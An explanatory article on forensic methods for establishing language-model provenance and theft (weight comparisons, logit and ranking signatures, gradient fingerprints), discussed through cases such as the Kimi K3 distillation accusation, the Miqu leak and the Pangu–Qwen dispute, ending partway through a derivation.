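# Gradients, Logits and Log-Probabilities as Evidence of Model Provenance and Theft

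## Model lineage, model theft and the signals an investigator can see

Model provenance is the history of an AI model: who trained it, on what data, and from which earlier model, if any. For large language models, that history is often missing and sometimes disputed. Training one from scratch is expensive, so many developers adjust a model that someone else trained, and some train their own on text written by a competitor's model. Either practice can leave traces in a model's weights (its learned parameters), its gradients and attention patterns, and the scores it gives to each candidate for the next word. Developers, auditors and researchers use those traces to test claims about where a model came from. Which tests they can run depends on which of these values they can obtain.

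In mid-July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights. A week later Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled it from Fable, a closed model made by the American company Anthropic, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier* (2026). Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. In September three American agencies repeated the charge in an official advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), writing that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. A Moonshot employee had already answered that Fable went public only two weeks before K3 did, and outside experts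 complained that officials had offered no evidence, according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*. The timing does not rule out distillation, because although two weeks is far too short to train a frontier model from nothing, a lab could fit a late round of fine-tuning into it.

The claim that K3 copies Fable could mean that the two models have the same weights, that K3 is a derivative made by modifying Fable's weights, or that K3 is a student, trained on Fable's answers and sharing no weights with it. Kratsios alleged the third, known as distillation, and not that weights were copied. Any resemblance could also have an innocent source, since two labs that train on much the same data for similar tasks will build models that often answer alike.

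Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually moves them only a little, so a derivative keeps much of its parent's numerical structure. A distilled student can start from its own weights, and nothing in the training forces them towards the teacher's. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) compared models by their weights alone, on small networks and on GPT-2, and every modified descendant scored above every independent or distilled model. Their test treats a distilled student as unrelated. In *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, Huang, Tong and Chen (2026) count a suspect model as derived if its maker modified the original or distilled it. Two papers can therefore both report success at detecting "derived" models but give the same student opposite labels.

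A model's lineage is its chain of descent from a base model. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees* warns that similarity between two models is not enough to establish that one came from the other, because two children of the same parent also look alike. Lineage matters even where nobody suspects theft, because a child inherits its parent's vulnerabilities. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) reports that adversarial prompts built against a base model work better on its descendants than on unrelated models. A model can also have several ancestors, since developers merge models and fine-tune models that others have already fine-tuned. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats provenance as a set of ancestors. Documentation seldom helps establish lineage. Hugging Face, the main public repository, held about 2.9 million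 models in July 2026, and *modelDNA* (2026) cites a measurement that more than 60% of the models there have no documented parentage.

### Leaks, licence breaches, distillation and swapped models

The simplest kind of model theft is a leak of the weights themselves. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, later confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model leaked by an employee of a business partner. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) discusses this leak alongside a breach of licence. Later in 2024 a team released Llama3-V, a model derived from the openly available MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, without crediting it. After public scrutiny the team admitted the violation and withdrew the model. When weights are free to download, as MiniCPM's were,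 an investigator has to establish that one model descends from the other, and whether that is an offence depends on the licence.

Distillation through an API, the interface by which paying customers send prompts to a hosted model, involves no copying of weights. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot on 30 September 2026, as Ruberry reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). Whether any of this is legally theft is contested. Several experts quoted by Shen point out that a model's output carries no copyright, and Anthropic framed its complaint as a violation of its terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic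 says it traced the campaigns by correlating IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, with corroboration in some cases from other firms. Such evidence can be strong on who sent the prompts, but it doesn't show how much of the harvested text went into a given model. Only an examination of the suspect model could begin to answer that.

Anthropic described the harvesting of written answers and written-out reasoning. These give a student model far less information about its teacher than textbook accounts of distillation suggest. Those accounts, including SiliconANGLE's account of the Kimi case, describe a student that learns from the teacher's full probability distribution, which an API that returns only text does not expose.

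In a fourth case, the victim is a customer whose provider advertises one model and serves another. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 requests to Claude over ten days and displayed the replies as Kimi's, and that DeepSeek did something similar with selected users. A provider could also substitute a smaller, cheaper model. The investigator here wants to know whether particular answers came from a particular set of weights, rather than whether two models share ancestry. A test that tolerates modification is unsuitable because a cheaper derivative of the advertised model would pass it.

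### From hidden state to text

All of these tests use some stage of the same calculation. When a user types "The capital of France is", the software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention sets how much each position draws on the tokens before it. At "is", for example, the model might put a large weight on "capital" and "France" and little on "The". These weights are the attention pattern for this input. They differ from the attention layers' parameters, which stay fixed whatever the user types.

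The output of the model's last layer, usually rescaled by a normalisation step, is a single list of numbers for the current position, called the hidden state *h*. The unembedding matrix *W* then turns *h* into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logits are ℓ = *Wh*, sometimes with a constant added for each token. In Olmo 3 8B, an open model, *W* has 100,352 rows and 4,096 columns, so about 100,000 scores are computed from about 4,000 numbers. The scores therefore cannot vary freely, and the constraints on them depend on *W*.

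The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

*p*ᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

A model with a vocabulary of only three tokens, "Paris", "Lyon" and "Nice", might give them logits of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Their natural logarithms, the log-probabilities or logprobs, are about −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408.

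Adding 5 to every logit makes them 7, 6 and 5. This multiplies each exponential, and their total, by *e*⁵ (about 148), so the probabilities don't change. Logprobs therefore determine the logits only up to an added constant, and an outsider who sees the logprobs cannot tell whether the logits were (2, 1, 0) or (7, 6, 5). The differences between logits are still recoverable, since "Paris" leads "Lyon" by 1 in both lists. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) remove the unknown constant by centring, which means subtracting the average from every entry. Centring either the logits (2, 1, 0) or the three logprobs gives (1, 0, −1). A complete set of logprobs is thus nearly as good as the logits for tests that depend on the geometry of the outputs.

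Finally, the software picks a token, often at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. An investigator learns little about the probabilities from one reply, since "Paris" could appear with a probability of 0.665, 0.2 or 0.99. Sending the prompt a thousand times and counting the replies would let the investigator estimate the probability of one token after one prompt only to within about three percentage points either way, whereas a single logprob gives it directly.

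Someone who holds the weights can also work backwards through the model's calculation to compute the gradient of an error measure, such as how little probability the model gave to the right answer. The gradient is how much the error would change if any one weight, or any part of the input, changed slightly.

### What each level of access shows

Researchers call possession of a model's weights white-box access, and the ability to send prompts and read replies black-box access. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide white-box tests into static tests, which compare the weights directly; forward-pass tests, which compare what happens inside the model as it processes an input; and backward-pass tests, which use gradients. Access to output probabilities or logits without the weights has no settled name. Shao and colleagues exclude logits from their black-box setting,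 while Huang and colleagues let a black-box auditor see output probabilities and even logits. It is clearer to call this grey-box access and keep "black-box" for access to text alone.

| Access | What the investigator receives | In the three-token example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (white-box) | Every parameter, and with them any activation, attention pattern or gradient | Every figure below, and the steps that led to it |
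| Full logit vectors (grey-box) | The raw score of every token in the vocabulary | Paris 2, Lyon 1, Nice 0 |
| Top-k logprobs (grey-box) | Log-probabilities of the k likeliest tokens | With k = 2: Paris −0.408, Lyon −1.408 |
| One logprob per token (grey-box) | The log-probability of the token the model produced | Paris −0.408 |
| Rankings (grey-box) | The order of the tokens, without values | Paris, Lyon, Nice |
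| Text (black-box) | The token itself | Paris |

The order is only approximate for rankings, because a ranking of all hundred thousand tokens in a real vocabulary can carry far more information than one logprob. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) shows that full rankings are enough to reconstruct an approximation of the unembedding matrix. A ranking of only the top five tokens carries far less information than a full ranking.

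Methods lower in the table tend to be less accurate. Shao and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which tests on weights were close to perfect, while tests on outputs were clearly less reliable. They attribute the gap to the network's non-linear functions, which compress information about the parameters before it reaches the output. A system prompt, a different sampling setting or light adaptation can also change the text a model writes, and *Stemma* (2026) identifies this dependence on particular responses as a weakness of existing black-box tests. Grey-box access would avoid some of these problems, but few commercial APIs still offer it.

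Every test involves two models and requires a certain level of access to each. Anthropic holds Fable's weights and can download K3's, so it could compare the two at the highest level of access in the table. If K3 was distilled from Fable, that comparison may well find nothing, because distillation doesn't copy weights. An independent researcher can also download K3 but gets from Fable only what its API returns. In a licence dispute, the reference model is often public and the suspect is available only through a commercial service. Some tests suit this situation because they need only text from the suspect. The investigator uses the reference model, usually with access to its weights, to search for unusual prompts with predictable replies, then checks whether the suspect gives the same replies.

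Finlayson and colleagues consider another case in their paper on rankings. Someone posts a file and claims it contains the leaked weights of a private model. The investigator can inspect the file fully but can query the genuine model only through an API, which reports token rankings. The investigator collects a few rankings and checks whether the posted unembedding matrix could produce each one from some hidden state. If no hidden state could produce one of the rankings, the file does not hold the API model's exact weights. If the matrix can produce them all, whoever posted the file almost certainly had access to the real weights.

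### Fingerprints and signatures

The ranking check relies on an exact property of one set of weights, called a signature here. A fingerprint is a looser trait, meant to survive modification so that it points to a whole lineage. Authors do not strictly separate the two terms, and Xu and colleagues define a fingerprint as a kind of signature, but the two behave very differently.

Xu and colleagues expect a good fingerprint to survive fine-tuning, pruning (deleting parts of the network), merging, and changes to the prompt or sampling. An investigator must be able to extract it reliably, and unrelated models must not share it. It should also leave the model unharmed and be hard for outsiders to detect or remove. Intrinsic fingerprints are present in any trained model without being planned. Invasive fingerprints are planted by the developer before release, for instance by training the model to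 give a secret reply to a secret prompt. A developer who did not plant one before release can rely only on intrinsic fingerprints.

Signatures are designed not to persist when a model's weights change. Finlayson and colleagues took 100 full rankings from a small model, Pythia 70M, then updated its weights once on a single document. No weight moved by more than 0.000122, but the updated model could not produce any of the 100 rankings. Reducing the numerical precision of the weights also destroyed the signature. The earlier paper by Finlayson and colleagues uses a different exact property, which is that each model's logits lie on its own high-dimensional ellipse. Normalisation places the hidden state on a sphere, and the unembedding matrix stretches that sphere into the ellipse. In their experiments, this property distinguished the finished Olmo 2 7B from the checkpoint saved just before it.

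A matching signature is very good evidence that an output came from exactly these weights, but a failed match is poor evidence of innocence. A stolen model that was compressed only to save memory would fail the ranking check. In the leaked-file example, a failed check likewise rules out an exact copy but not a real leak that somebody has since converted. This sensitivity to changes in the weights is useful when a customer suspects that the served model has changed, because the customer wants to know about any change. A matching fingerprint supports a claim of shared ancestry but cannot by itself identify which model in the family the investigator has.

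### How researchers score a test

Most tests produce a similarity score between the reference model and the suspect. A score of 0.8 is informative only when compared with the scores of unrelated models. Investigators usually start from the null hypothesis that the suspect is unrelated to the reference model, then estimate the p-value, which is the probability of a score at least as high as the suspect's if that hypothesis is true. A simple way to estimate it is to score a collection of models known to be unrelated, count those that score at least as high as the suspect, add one to the count and divide by the size of the collection plus one. If 2 of 199 unrelated models score at least as high, the p-value is 3/200, or 0.015. The probability that the suspect is innocent is a different quantity, because it also depends on how common copying was among the models under suspicion.

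The size of the collection limits how small a p-value can be. Thakur and Khoury report that their method correctly identified 3 related and 7 unrelated models in a case study on public LLaMA-2 checkpoints. That is encouraging, but with only those seven unrelated models for comparison, no suspect could get a p-value below 1/8 by this count, however high it scored.

The choice of comparison models matters at least as much as their number. When a lab distils a model, the teacher tends to give high probability to the student's answers. But any competent model gives high probability to the correct answer to an easy question, and models with overlapping training data agree on harder ones too. The test by Huang and colleagues therefore checks whether the teacher is more confident in the student's answers than uninvolved models are. An investigator who compared the teacher only with weak or very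 different models would nearly always find that it was more confident.

Papers usually rate a method across many cases by its AUC, or area under the curve (also written AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen related pair of models scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose three related pairs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four unrelated pairs score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Comparing each related pair with each unrelated pair gives twelve comparisons. The related pair scores higher in all of them except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

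The AUC does not depend on a threshold, but an accuser has to choose one. At a threshold of 0.45, the method catches two of the three related pairs and wrongly flags one of the four unrelated pairs, a false positive rate of 25%. At 0.6, it still catches two of the three related pairs and flags no unrelated ones. The true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate is therefore often more useful than the AUC. It is the share of related models a method finds when it may wrongly flag no more than, say, 1% of unrelated ones. *modelDNA* treats a false accusation as the worst failure a lineage tool can have, which seems right for anyone who means to publish a charge or go to court. Such a low rate is hard to verify, because in a test set of 100 unrelated models, 1% is a single model. Huang and colleagues evaluated 154 models, which is a lot for this field, but these came from 19 architectures,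 and variants of one architecture are not independent trials.

Some methods guard against missing a true ancestor. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* presents a method that returns a set of candidate ancestors and guarantees, at a confidence level chosen beforehand, that the set includes every true ancestor. The method tries to keep the set small, but the guarantee still allows it to include unrelated models. A developer who finds its own model in the set therefore has reason to investigate further, but not yet enough evidence to accuse anyone of theft.

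## Comparing the weights themselves

Anyone who can compute a suspect model's gradients or attention patterns has its weights and can compare them directly with the reference model's. This comparison needs few prompts or none, and often runs on a single ordinary computer. Gradient and attention tests are worth the extra effort only where they reveal something the direct comparison misses.

The simplest method subtracts each weight in one model from the corresponding weight in the other and measures the total distance. This distance can be misleading. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which related models were sometimes further apart than unrelated ones. Long fine-tuning can move a derivative far from its parent, and there is no natural threshold for calling two models close. The method also assumes that the same position in both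 files holds the same part of the model, which need not be true.

### Hidden units and their order

Besides attention, each layer of a language model has a feed-forward block made of thousands of hidden units (14,336 per layer in Llama 3.1 8B). In a common design called a gated linear unit, or GLU, the block turns its input *x* into

*f*(*x*) = *D*(σ(*Gx*) ⊙ *Ux*)

The gate matrix *G* and the up-projection matrix *U* have one row for each hidden unit, and *D* has one column for each. σ is a fixed non-linear function, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The output is a sum of contributions from the units, so their order makes no difference. Swapping the first two rows of both *G* and *U*, along with the first two columns of *D*, changes the file but not the model's answers.

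A number-by-number comparison fails on such a file. If three units had weights of 1, 5 and 9, and a copy listed them as 9, 1 and 5, the copy would differ in every position. An investigator can first match the corresponding units, which is called alignment, or compare only quantities that reordering leaves unchanged, called invariants. The arbitrary order also helps the investigator, who can use it to calculate exactly how unlikely a resemblance would be by chance.

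### An exact p-value from shuffled copies

Zhu and colleagues test the null hypothesis that two models started from independent random initialisations, meaning that one model's random initial weights were unrelated to the other's. Under this definition, a distilled student is independent of its teacher, and so are two models trained on identical data from different random starts.

Before training, the hidden units in a block are interchangeable, because the software draws all their weights in the same way. Standard training algorithms then apply the same rule to every unit, so starting with the units in a different order would produce the same model with its units in that order. A shuffled copy of the finished model is therefore as probable as the model itself, a property statisticians call exchangeability. An investigator can create as many alternative versions of the model as needed by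 shuffling its units, without training anything.

The test compares the suspect with the reference model and with, say, 99 shuffled copies of the reference model. If the two models are independent, the reference model should resemble the suspect no more than the copies do, so its rank among the 100 is random. If the suspect descends from the reference model and nobody has reordered its units, the reference model should rank first, which gives a p-value of 1/100. This is the count-and-add-one calculation described earlier, with shuffled copies in place of unrelated models, so nobody has to find suitable unrelated models or argue about whether they are representative. The p-value is exact, meaning that independent models get a value of 0.05 or less 5% of the time. This guarantee holds whatever data the two developers used and requires assumptions about the training of only one of the models,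 so a developer who knows how its own model was trained can use the test without trusting the suspect's developer.

Reaching a p-value of one in a million this way would take about a million comparisons. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by matching the hidden units of the two models one-to-one so that their total similarity is as high as possible. They then check how well the matching preserves the units' order. If one model derives from the other, unit 1 should match unit 1, unit 2 unit 2, and so on. If the models are independent, the matching is a random shuffle, and a standard formula gives the chance that a shuffle of thousands of units comes out nearly in order. Units can be shuffled separately in each layer, so each layer gives an independent p-value, and the researchers combine these into one.

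They applied these tests to 21 open-weight models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. According to public documentation, 69 pairs are related and 141 are not. The tests identified all 69 related pairs, often with p-values below roughly 10⁻³⁰⁸, the limit of the computer's usual number format. One derivative, Llemma, had been trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2's training, or 37.5% as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. Comparing the models' next-token probabilities worked much less well. CodeLlama's outputs differed more from Llama 2's than the original Llama's did, even though CodeLlama was derived from Llama 2 and the original Llama and Llama 2 were trained independently from the start.

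Zhu and colleagues also found that the weights of Miqu, the leaked Mistral model, are not independent of those of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 70B, so the two models are related. Llama 3.1 70B has a similar name and size to Llama 2 70B, but the test found no evidence that their weights are related (p = 0.57).

The guarantee protects against false accusations, but the test can still miss a copy. It can detect one only if both models have the same architecture and the suspect's units are still in their inherited order. If someone shuffles the units after fine-tuning, the p-value remains valid but will probably be large, so the derivative will look independent. The guarantee itself would fail if the reference model's training treated units differently according to their position, for instance by giving each its own learning rate, but few developers do this.

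### Matching units by their activations

Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for suspects that might have reordered units or a changed architecture. In a GLU block, each unit has a row in *G* and a row in *U*. They conjecture that, in general, nobody can reorder the rows of one matrix and keep the block's output without reordering the rows of the other in the same way.

The method runs both models on the same text and records two values for each unit at each token, one from the gate and one from the up-projection. It then matches the two models' units twice, once using the gate values and once using the up-projection values. If unit 7 of the reference model has become unit 212 of the suspect, both matchings should pair 7 with 212. If the models are unrelated, the two matchings should agree only by chance. The score measures how closely the matchings agree, so reordering the units does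 not affect it.

The investigator can compare any layer of one model with any layer of the other, even if the blocks differ in size, and so find the parts that the two models share. Meta has said that it made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, and the test identified which layers of the larger model supplied the layers of the smaller one. If a model has no GLU blocks, the researchers train a GLU block to imitate the existing one and compare the substitutes. GPT-2 and a fine-tuned version of it scored about 3 × 10⁻⁶¹, while GPT-2 and the original GPT scored 0.36. The test still detected a derivative of Llama 2 when the researchers replaced any one of its feed-forward blocks with a newly trained block twice as wide.

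The scores from this test behave like p-values but have not been proved to be p-values. Two models that learned from similar text might develop units with similar roles, and both matchings could then pair those units even if neither model was copied from the other. Zhang (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, cites this as a reason to distrust precise p-values for feed-forward units. The scores for the 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be. Zhu and colleagues also trained two OLMo models on the same data from different random starts. At four points in training, the scores ranged from 0.027 to 0.81 and were not consistently low, as they would be if the test kept finding a false match. That comparison stopped at 18 billion tokens, whereas commercial models train on trillions.

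Neither test distinguishes a parent from its child, or either from a sibling. Strictly, a match also doesn't show that one developer used another's trained weights. Zhang trained four small models, using two random seeds and two datasets. Models with the same seed matched even when trained on different data, while models with the same data and different seeds did not. *SeedPrints* reports that traces of the initial seed remain detectable throughout training. One laboratory could easily start two projects from the same seed. Between rival companies, a shared seed is a much less plausible explanation, since both would have to generate the same random numbers and arrange them in the same way.

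### Comparing disguised weights without running the models

Reordering is one of several ways to change a model's weights without changing its behaviour. Attention uses a query matrix and a key matrix together, so doubling every number in one and halving every number in the other leaves the result unchanged. Someone can also reorder the positions in the hidden state, provided they reorder the weights in every layer to match.

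*AWM* (Zeng, Chen et al., 2026) combines alignment with an invariant. It first compares the two models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input, to find which positions have moved or changed sign. This is another one-to-one matching problem. After undoing those changes, it compares the query and key matrices with centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA checks whether rows that resemble each other in one matrix also do so in the other, rather than comparing entries directly. Rotating a whole matrix doesn't change those relationships, so it doesn't change the score.

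Zeng and colleagues tested AWM on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models. The related models had been through fine-tuning, further pretraining, reinforcement learning, pruning, extension to images or other media, or upcycling (turning a model into a larger one and training it further). AWM separated every related pair from every unrelated one in under 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card. REEF, which compares internal activations, had an AUC of 0.778 on the same pairs. Zeng and colleagues describe AWM's risk of false positives as near zero, but 90 unrelated pairs are too few to establish that. A method that wrongly flagged 3% of unrelated pairs would still have about a 6% chance of making no errors in 90 independent trials.

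An investigator can also compare invariants instead of aligning units, as Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) do in *Ghost in the Transformer*. Their method, GhostSpec, multiplies each layer's query matrix by its key matrix and its value matrix by its output matrix. Paired changes cancel in these products, just as 2 × 3 and 4 × 1.5 both make 6. GhostSpec then computes each product's singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches space in different directions. Reordering or rotating the axes changes the matrix's entries but not its singular values.

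GhostSpec keeps the largest singular values, because fine-tuning mostly affects the directions with small singular values. It rescales them to run from 0 to 1 and measures the average squared difference between the two models' values. When one model has more layers than the other, GhostSpec also pairs the layers in order and adds a penalty for each layer skipped. In an early version of the comparison, which used the four attention matrices separately, the average difference was 0.0002 between Llama 2 7B and its fine-tuned descendants and 0.0183 between it and unrelated models.

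The benefit is clearest on disguised models. When Wang and colleagues reordered the weights of a copy of Llama 2 7B, GhostSpec scored the copy at 0.976 out of 1, while a plain cosine comparison of parameters gave 0.386. On 55 pairs of models, GhostSpec's best F1 was 0.987. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a method misses related pairs or flags unrelated ones. This score uses the threshold that worked best on those same pairs, so the method would probably do a little worse on new ones. Singular values also omit the directions in which a matrix stretches its inputs, and models without common ancestry can have partly similar values. The unrelated model OPT-6.7B scored 0.50 against Llama 2 7B, well below the 0.89 of a heavily pruned descendant but far from zero.

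### The Pangu dispute

In the summer of 2025, a much cruder statistic started a public dispute. Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning its layers contain many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and use only some of them for each token. On 4 July, a group calling itself Honest AGI posted a paper on GitHub alleging that Huawei had upcycled the model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B instead of training it from scratch. According to Dunya News's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, the paper also alleged copyright violation, fabricated technical reporting and false claims about Huawei's investment in the training.

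*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) compares two models using the query, key, value and output matrices from every layer. It calculates the standard deviation of each matrix's entries, so a 48-layer model yields a sequence of 48 standard deviations for its query matrices, another for its key matrices, and so on. It then rescales each sequence and calculates its correlation with the corresponding sequence from the other model. A correlation of 1 means that the two sequences rise and fall in perfect proportion.

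Honest AGI computed this statistic from attention parameters rather than attention patterns, so it did not have to run either model on a prompt. The result does not directly show whether Pangu and Qwen attend to the same words.

The reported correlations between Pangu and Qwen-2.5 14B were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for the keys, 0.939 for the values and 0.973 for the outputs. These average 0.927, the widely quoted figure. Most pairs among the paper's twelve models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also showed that known derivatives keep their parents' curves, including Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba upcycled from a smaller Qwen model. The feed-forward parameters of Pangu and Qwen-2.5 14B had similar distributions too.

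Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab rejected the accusation on 5 July, saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large-scale model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). Critics had also found a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code, and the lab replied that it strictly followed open-source licence requirements (zhangxinyue, TMTPost, 2025). The notice is evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, which Huawei did not dispute, but code can be reused without the weights.

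The correlation of 0.927 is weaker evidence than it looks. The method reduces the millions of numbers in each matrix to a single standard deviation. Standard deviations can also change gradually with depth, and two sequences that drift the same way correlate strongly. The sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 4, 9, 16 have a correlation of 0.98, although different rules produced them. A p-value that treats 48 neighbouring layers as independent observations will therefore exaggerate the significance of a match.

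Shuffled copies can't fix the calculation either, because reordering a matrix's entries doesn't change their standard deviation, so every shuffled copy of Qwen would tie with the original. The statistic needs a large set of unrelated models for comparison, and Honest AGI had only twelve models in total. The paper also reports correlations from 0.4 to 0.9 within the Qwen family. If Alibaba trained those models separately, as developers often do with different sizes, similar training methods alone can produce a correlation close to Pangu's. That doesn't show that models from two unrelated companies would reach 0.927, and the Pangu pair was a clear outlier in Honest AGI's comparison. But the comparison is too small to show how often such an outlier would occur by chance.

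Zhang's analysis, published in August 2025, is much harder to explain away because it compares the arrangement of the weights and not just their spread. The two models have different vocabularies but share 101,486 tokens. Each model represents a token as a list of 5,120 numbers, and Zhang calculated the rotation that best turns one model's lists into the other's. Two independent models might both place related words near each other, but each would use its own arbitrary axes, so the best rotation should mix all the positions in the lists. For Pangu and Qwen, it was close to a reordering, in which each position in one model corresponds to a single position in the other.

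A perfect reordering would have scored 5,120, and this one scored 3,862. Zhang bounds the p-value by

*p* ≤ *n*! × exp(−*c*²/2)

where *n* is the number of positions and *c* is the score. The factor *n*! allows for the fact that the method picks the best of all possible reorderings. With 5,120 positions, a score below about 280 would be no evidence at all, because the bound would exceed 1. At 3,862 the bound is below 10⁻³'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Zhang concedes that the formula is approximate and that rounding errors make the true p-value much larger. Yet half the observed score would still be far above 280. The attention matrices and the feed-forward modules also matched, while the same method found no significant match between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, or between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

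Zhang concluded that Pangu Pro MoE reuses weights from Qwen-2.5 14B. The calculation is symmetrical and cannot show which model came first, so Zhang inferred the direction from the release dates, about nine months apart. Honest AGI's analysis has since disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy. Huawei's denial came a month before Zhang's paper, so it does not address the paper's evidence. The case for reuse now rests mainly on Zhang's analysis, which anyone with the two sets of published weights can repeat.

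## Gradients

An investigator can compute a model's gradients with respect to its weights or its inputs, and the two give different information. Suppose a model has a single weight, *w* = 3, and multiplies it by the input *x* = 2 to give 6. Raising the weight by 0.01 raises the output by 0.02, so the gradient with respect to the weight equals the input, 2. Raising the input by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, so the gradient with respect to the input equals the weight, 3.

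This contrast is less clear in a full network, because each gradient also depends on the other layers. Weight gradients have one entry for every weight, so a modern model has billions. For input gradients, the inputs are the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, because a token itself can't be changed by a small amount. If the investigator tracks several outputs, the input gradients form a table called the Jacobian matrix, with a row for each output and a column for each input number. Computing either kind of gradient exactly requires the weights.

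Few researchers have tried to identify language models by their gradients. *SoK* (2025), a survey and benchmark of fingerprinting methods, found only one method that did so, TensorGuard, which uses weight gradients. A later method, ZeroPrint, estimates something like an input gradient from text alone. Huang and colleagues name only these two in their 2026 review of the field.

### How TensorGuard builds a fingerprint

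*Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (Wu, Zhao and Wang, 2025) presents TensorGuard as a tool for checking licences. Meta's Llama 3 licence, for example, requires derivatives to keep "Llama 3" in their names, and an auditor could use TensorGuard to look for derivatives that don't.

TensorGuard assembles a model's files into one complete set of weights. It sorts the layers by name into attention, feed-forward, embedding, normalisation and unclassified layers, and samples up to three of each. Each sampled layer then receives a noisy vector *x* as its input. The noise may be random, limited to low or high frequencies, or adversarial, meaning calculated to raise the loss as much as possible. Fixed random seeds give every model the same noise. For a layer with weight matrix *W*, the calculation is

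*o* = *xW*

*L* = ‖*o*‖

*G* = *x*ᵀ(*o*/‖*o*‖)

Here *o* is the layer's output, and the loss *L* is the output's length ‖*o*‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so the calculation uses no labels. *G* is the gradient of *L* with respect to the weights. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the *i*th entry of *x* times the *j*th entry of *o*/‖*o*‖, the output rescaled to length 1.

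TensorGuard then reduces these gradients to 16 numbers. Nine are the mean, standard deviation and Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) for each of three layer types (attention, feed-forward and embedding). Five more describe the whole model, using the same three statistics plus skewness (how lopsided the values are) and kurtosis (how common extreme values are). The last two are the number of parameters and layers. TensorGuard repeats the process 30 times and averages the results.

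TensorGuard sorts models into families by compressing the 16 numbers into two and applying K-means clustering. K-means assigns each model to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its models, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The centres usually start at random, but Wu and colleagues start them at the fingerprints of known base models.

The experiment covered eight base models and 50 derivatives from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families. TensorGuard matched 47 of the derivatives (94%) to the right base model. Ordinary K-means matched only 54%, so the fingerprints do not form clear groups by themselves, and an auditor needs a list of candidate base models. TensorGuard labels a model as unknown if it lies too far from every cluster centre. But every derivative came from one of the eight base models, so the experiment doesn't measure how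 often TensorGuard would wrongly match an unrelated model to one of these families.

Each model took at least an hour and used 20 to 30 GB of memory on a data-centre graphics card. AWM, the weight comparison described earlier, takes under 30 seconds on a consumer card.

### What the 16 numbers measure

A small example shows what *G* contains. Let *x* = (1, 2), and let *W* be the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. The output is then also (1, 2), with length √5 ≈ 2.236, and rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.447, 0.894). The gradient is

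| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.447 | 0.894 |
| Row 2 | 0.894 | 1.789 |

The squares of these entries are 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 3.2. They add up to 5, so the Frobenius norm is √5, the same as the length of *x*. If we replace *W* with a matrix whose rows are (0, 3) and (4, 0), the output becomes (8, 3), and the rows of *G* become (0.936, 0.351) and (1.873, 0.702). All four entries have changed, but their squares still add up to 5.

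This happens with any weights. If *u* stands for the rescaled output *o*/‖*o*‖, then

‖*G*‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ²*u*ⱼ² = (Σᵢ *x*ᵢ²)(Σⱼ *u*ⱼ²) = ‖*x*‖² × 1

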